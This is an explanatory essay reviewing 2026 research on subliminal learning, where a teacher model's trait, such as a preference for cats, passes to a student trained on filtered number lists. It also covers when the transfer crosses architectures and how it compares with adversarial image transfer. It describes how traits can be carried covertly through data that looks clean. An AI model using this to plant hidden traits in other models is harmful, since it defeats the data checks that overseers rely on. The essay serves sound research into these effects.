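### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A language model can pick up something specific to its teacher, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it often outputs "cat".

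The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen2.5-7B student chose "cat" in 91.1% of its answers after training, up from 3.1% before. A student trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction chose "cat" in 2.9%.

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small digit classifier. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses a version with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs. The teacher learns to classify digits while its training ignores the extra outputs. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its digit outputs can then classify real digits. In a similar experiment, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports 75.2% accuracy when teacher and student shared their starting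 weights and 9.5% when they did not.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why shared starting weights help. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the extra outputs for some input respond to small changes in the weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and

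$$\Delta \cdot (\eta\, J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

Whatever the input, the student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. Because the teacher's weights classify digits, the student gets better at classifying them too. If the two start from different weights, their outputs differ mainly because the starting networks differ, and there is no reason to expect the student to move along Δ.

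Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much shared starting weights matter in language models. They compared versions of Pythia-160M trained on the same text but with different starting weights, a different text order, or both. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median rise among those students in the probability of naming that animal.

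| Shared by teacher and student, besides the text | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is much weaker. Shared starting weights mattered less in a second model family, OLMo-1B, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model, 3.4 for models that shared only training text, and 2.1 for models that shared only starting weights.

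Transfer between model families is mostly weak or absent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student and a Qwen student trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for the Qwen student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that skill at counting letters can pass through answers to unrelated questions when teacher and student are the same model, but a student from the Nemotron family scored only 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

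The signal also seems to depend on accidental structure in the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights makes transfer substantially stronger.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it often disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. But Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, and Tang and colleagues both found the effect when training all the weights.

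### Why relabelled images cross architectures

Networks of several other architectures learned to classify photographs from relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, whereas number lists rarely pass a strong preference to a model from another family. This contrast supports the view that perturbations carry information about the data and number lists carry information about one model's weights, but the two experiments also test for different things. A student that classifies photographs well has learned something true of photographs in general. Researchers gave one teacher its preference for cats, so there may be no regularity in the world for a student from another family to learn.

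The experiments also differ in whether the teacher and student convert hidden activations to outputs in the same way. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the digit classifier by giving the student new random weights in one part at a time. Each set of outputs has its own final layer, called a head, which takes the last hidden layer's activation, h, as input. The student learns to make Ah match the teacher's value, where A is the head for the extra outputs. When both networks have the same A and there are enough extra outputs, the student can match them only by reproducing the teacher's h. A digit head like the teacher's can then classify digits correctly from the student's h.

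The results fit this account. Students with entirely new hidden layers still learned to classify digits if there were enough extra outputs, and so did a convolutional student of a fully connected teacher. A new head for the extra outputs severely disrupted learning. With a new digit head, accuracy stayed at chance because the student had no way to learn which output stood for which digit.

Relabelled images avoid this problem. Every network trained on CIFAR-10 uses the same output for "deer", and the student learns its final layer from those labels, so it can interpret them without the source's weights. The failure of the digit experiment with different starting weights does not show that the teacher's outputs contained only model-specific information, because another network may have been unable to decode them.

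Language models have a partial equivalent in their vocabulary. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, preferences passed between Pythia models with different starting weights, and sharing starting weights gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include ones for animal names, which have the same meaning in both models. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, but almost none occurred from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

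Number lists can contain a signal that other models could also learn from. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that preserved only how often the Pythia teacher used each number. These retained 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. In OLMo, similar lists retained only 5% to 36%. Number frequencies alone can therefore carry a preference, but their effect depends on the student.

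Adversarial transfer resembles the relabelling experiments in that the two networks don't need shared starting weights or matching hidden coordinates. The attacker changes pixels and counts the resulting class labels, and both networks use the same pixels and labels. Internal features may still matter, because Brockers and colleagues found that students with new hidden layers developed representations closer to the teacher's as they learned to match its outputs. A student trained on relabelled images might likewise rebuild some of the source's features.

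One could measure how much model-specific information relabelled images carry by using the main comparison from subliminal learning. Some students would start from the source's initial weights and others from new ones, and all would train on the same relabelled images. If both groups were equally accurate on ordinary photographs but the first repeated more of the source's particular mistakes, the perturbations would contain both model-specific information and information that students can learn from new starting weights. Only the second kind could help explain why attacks transfer between independently trained networks.
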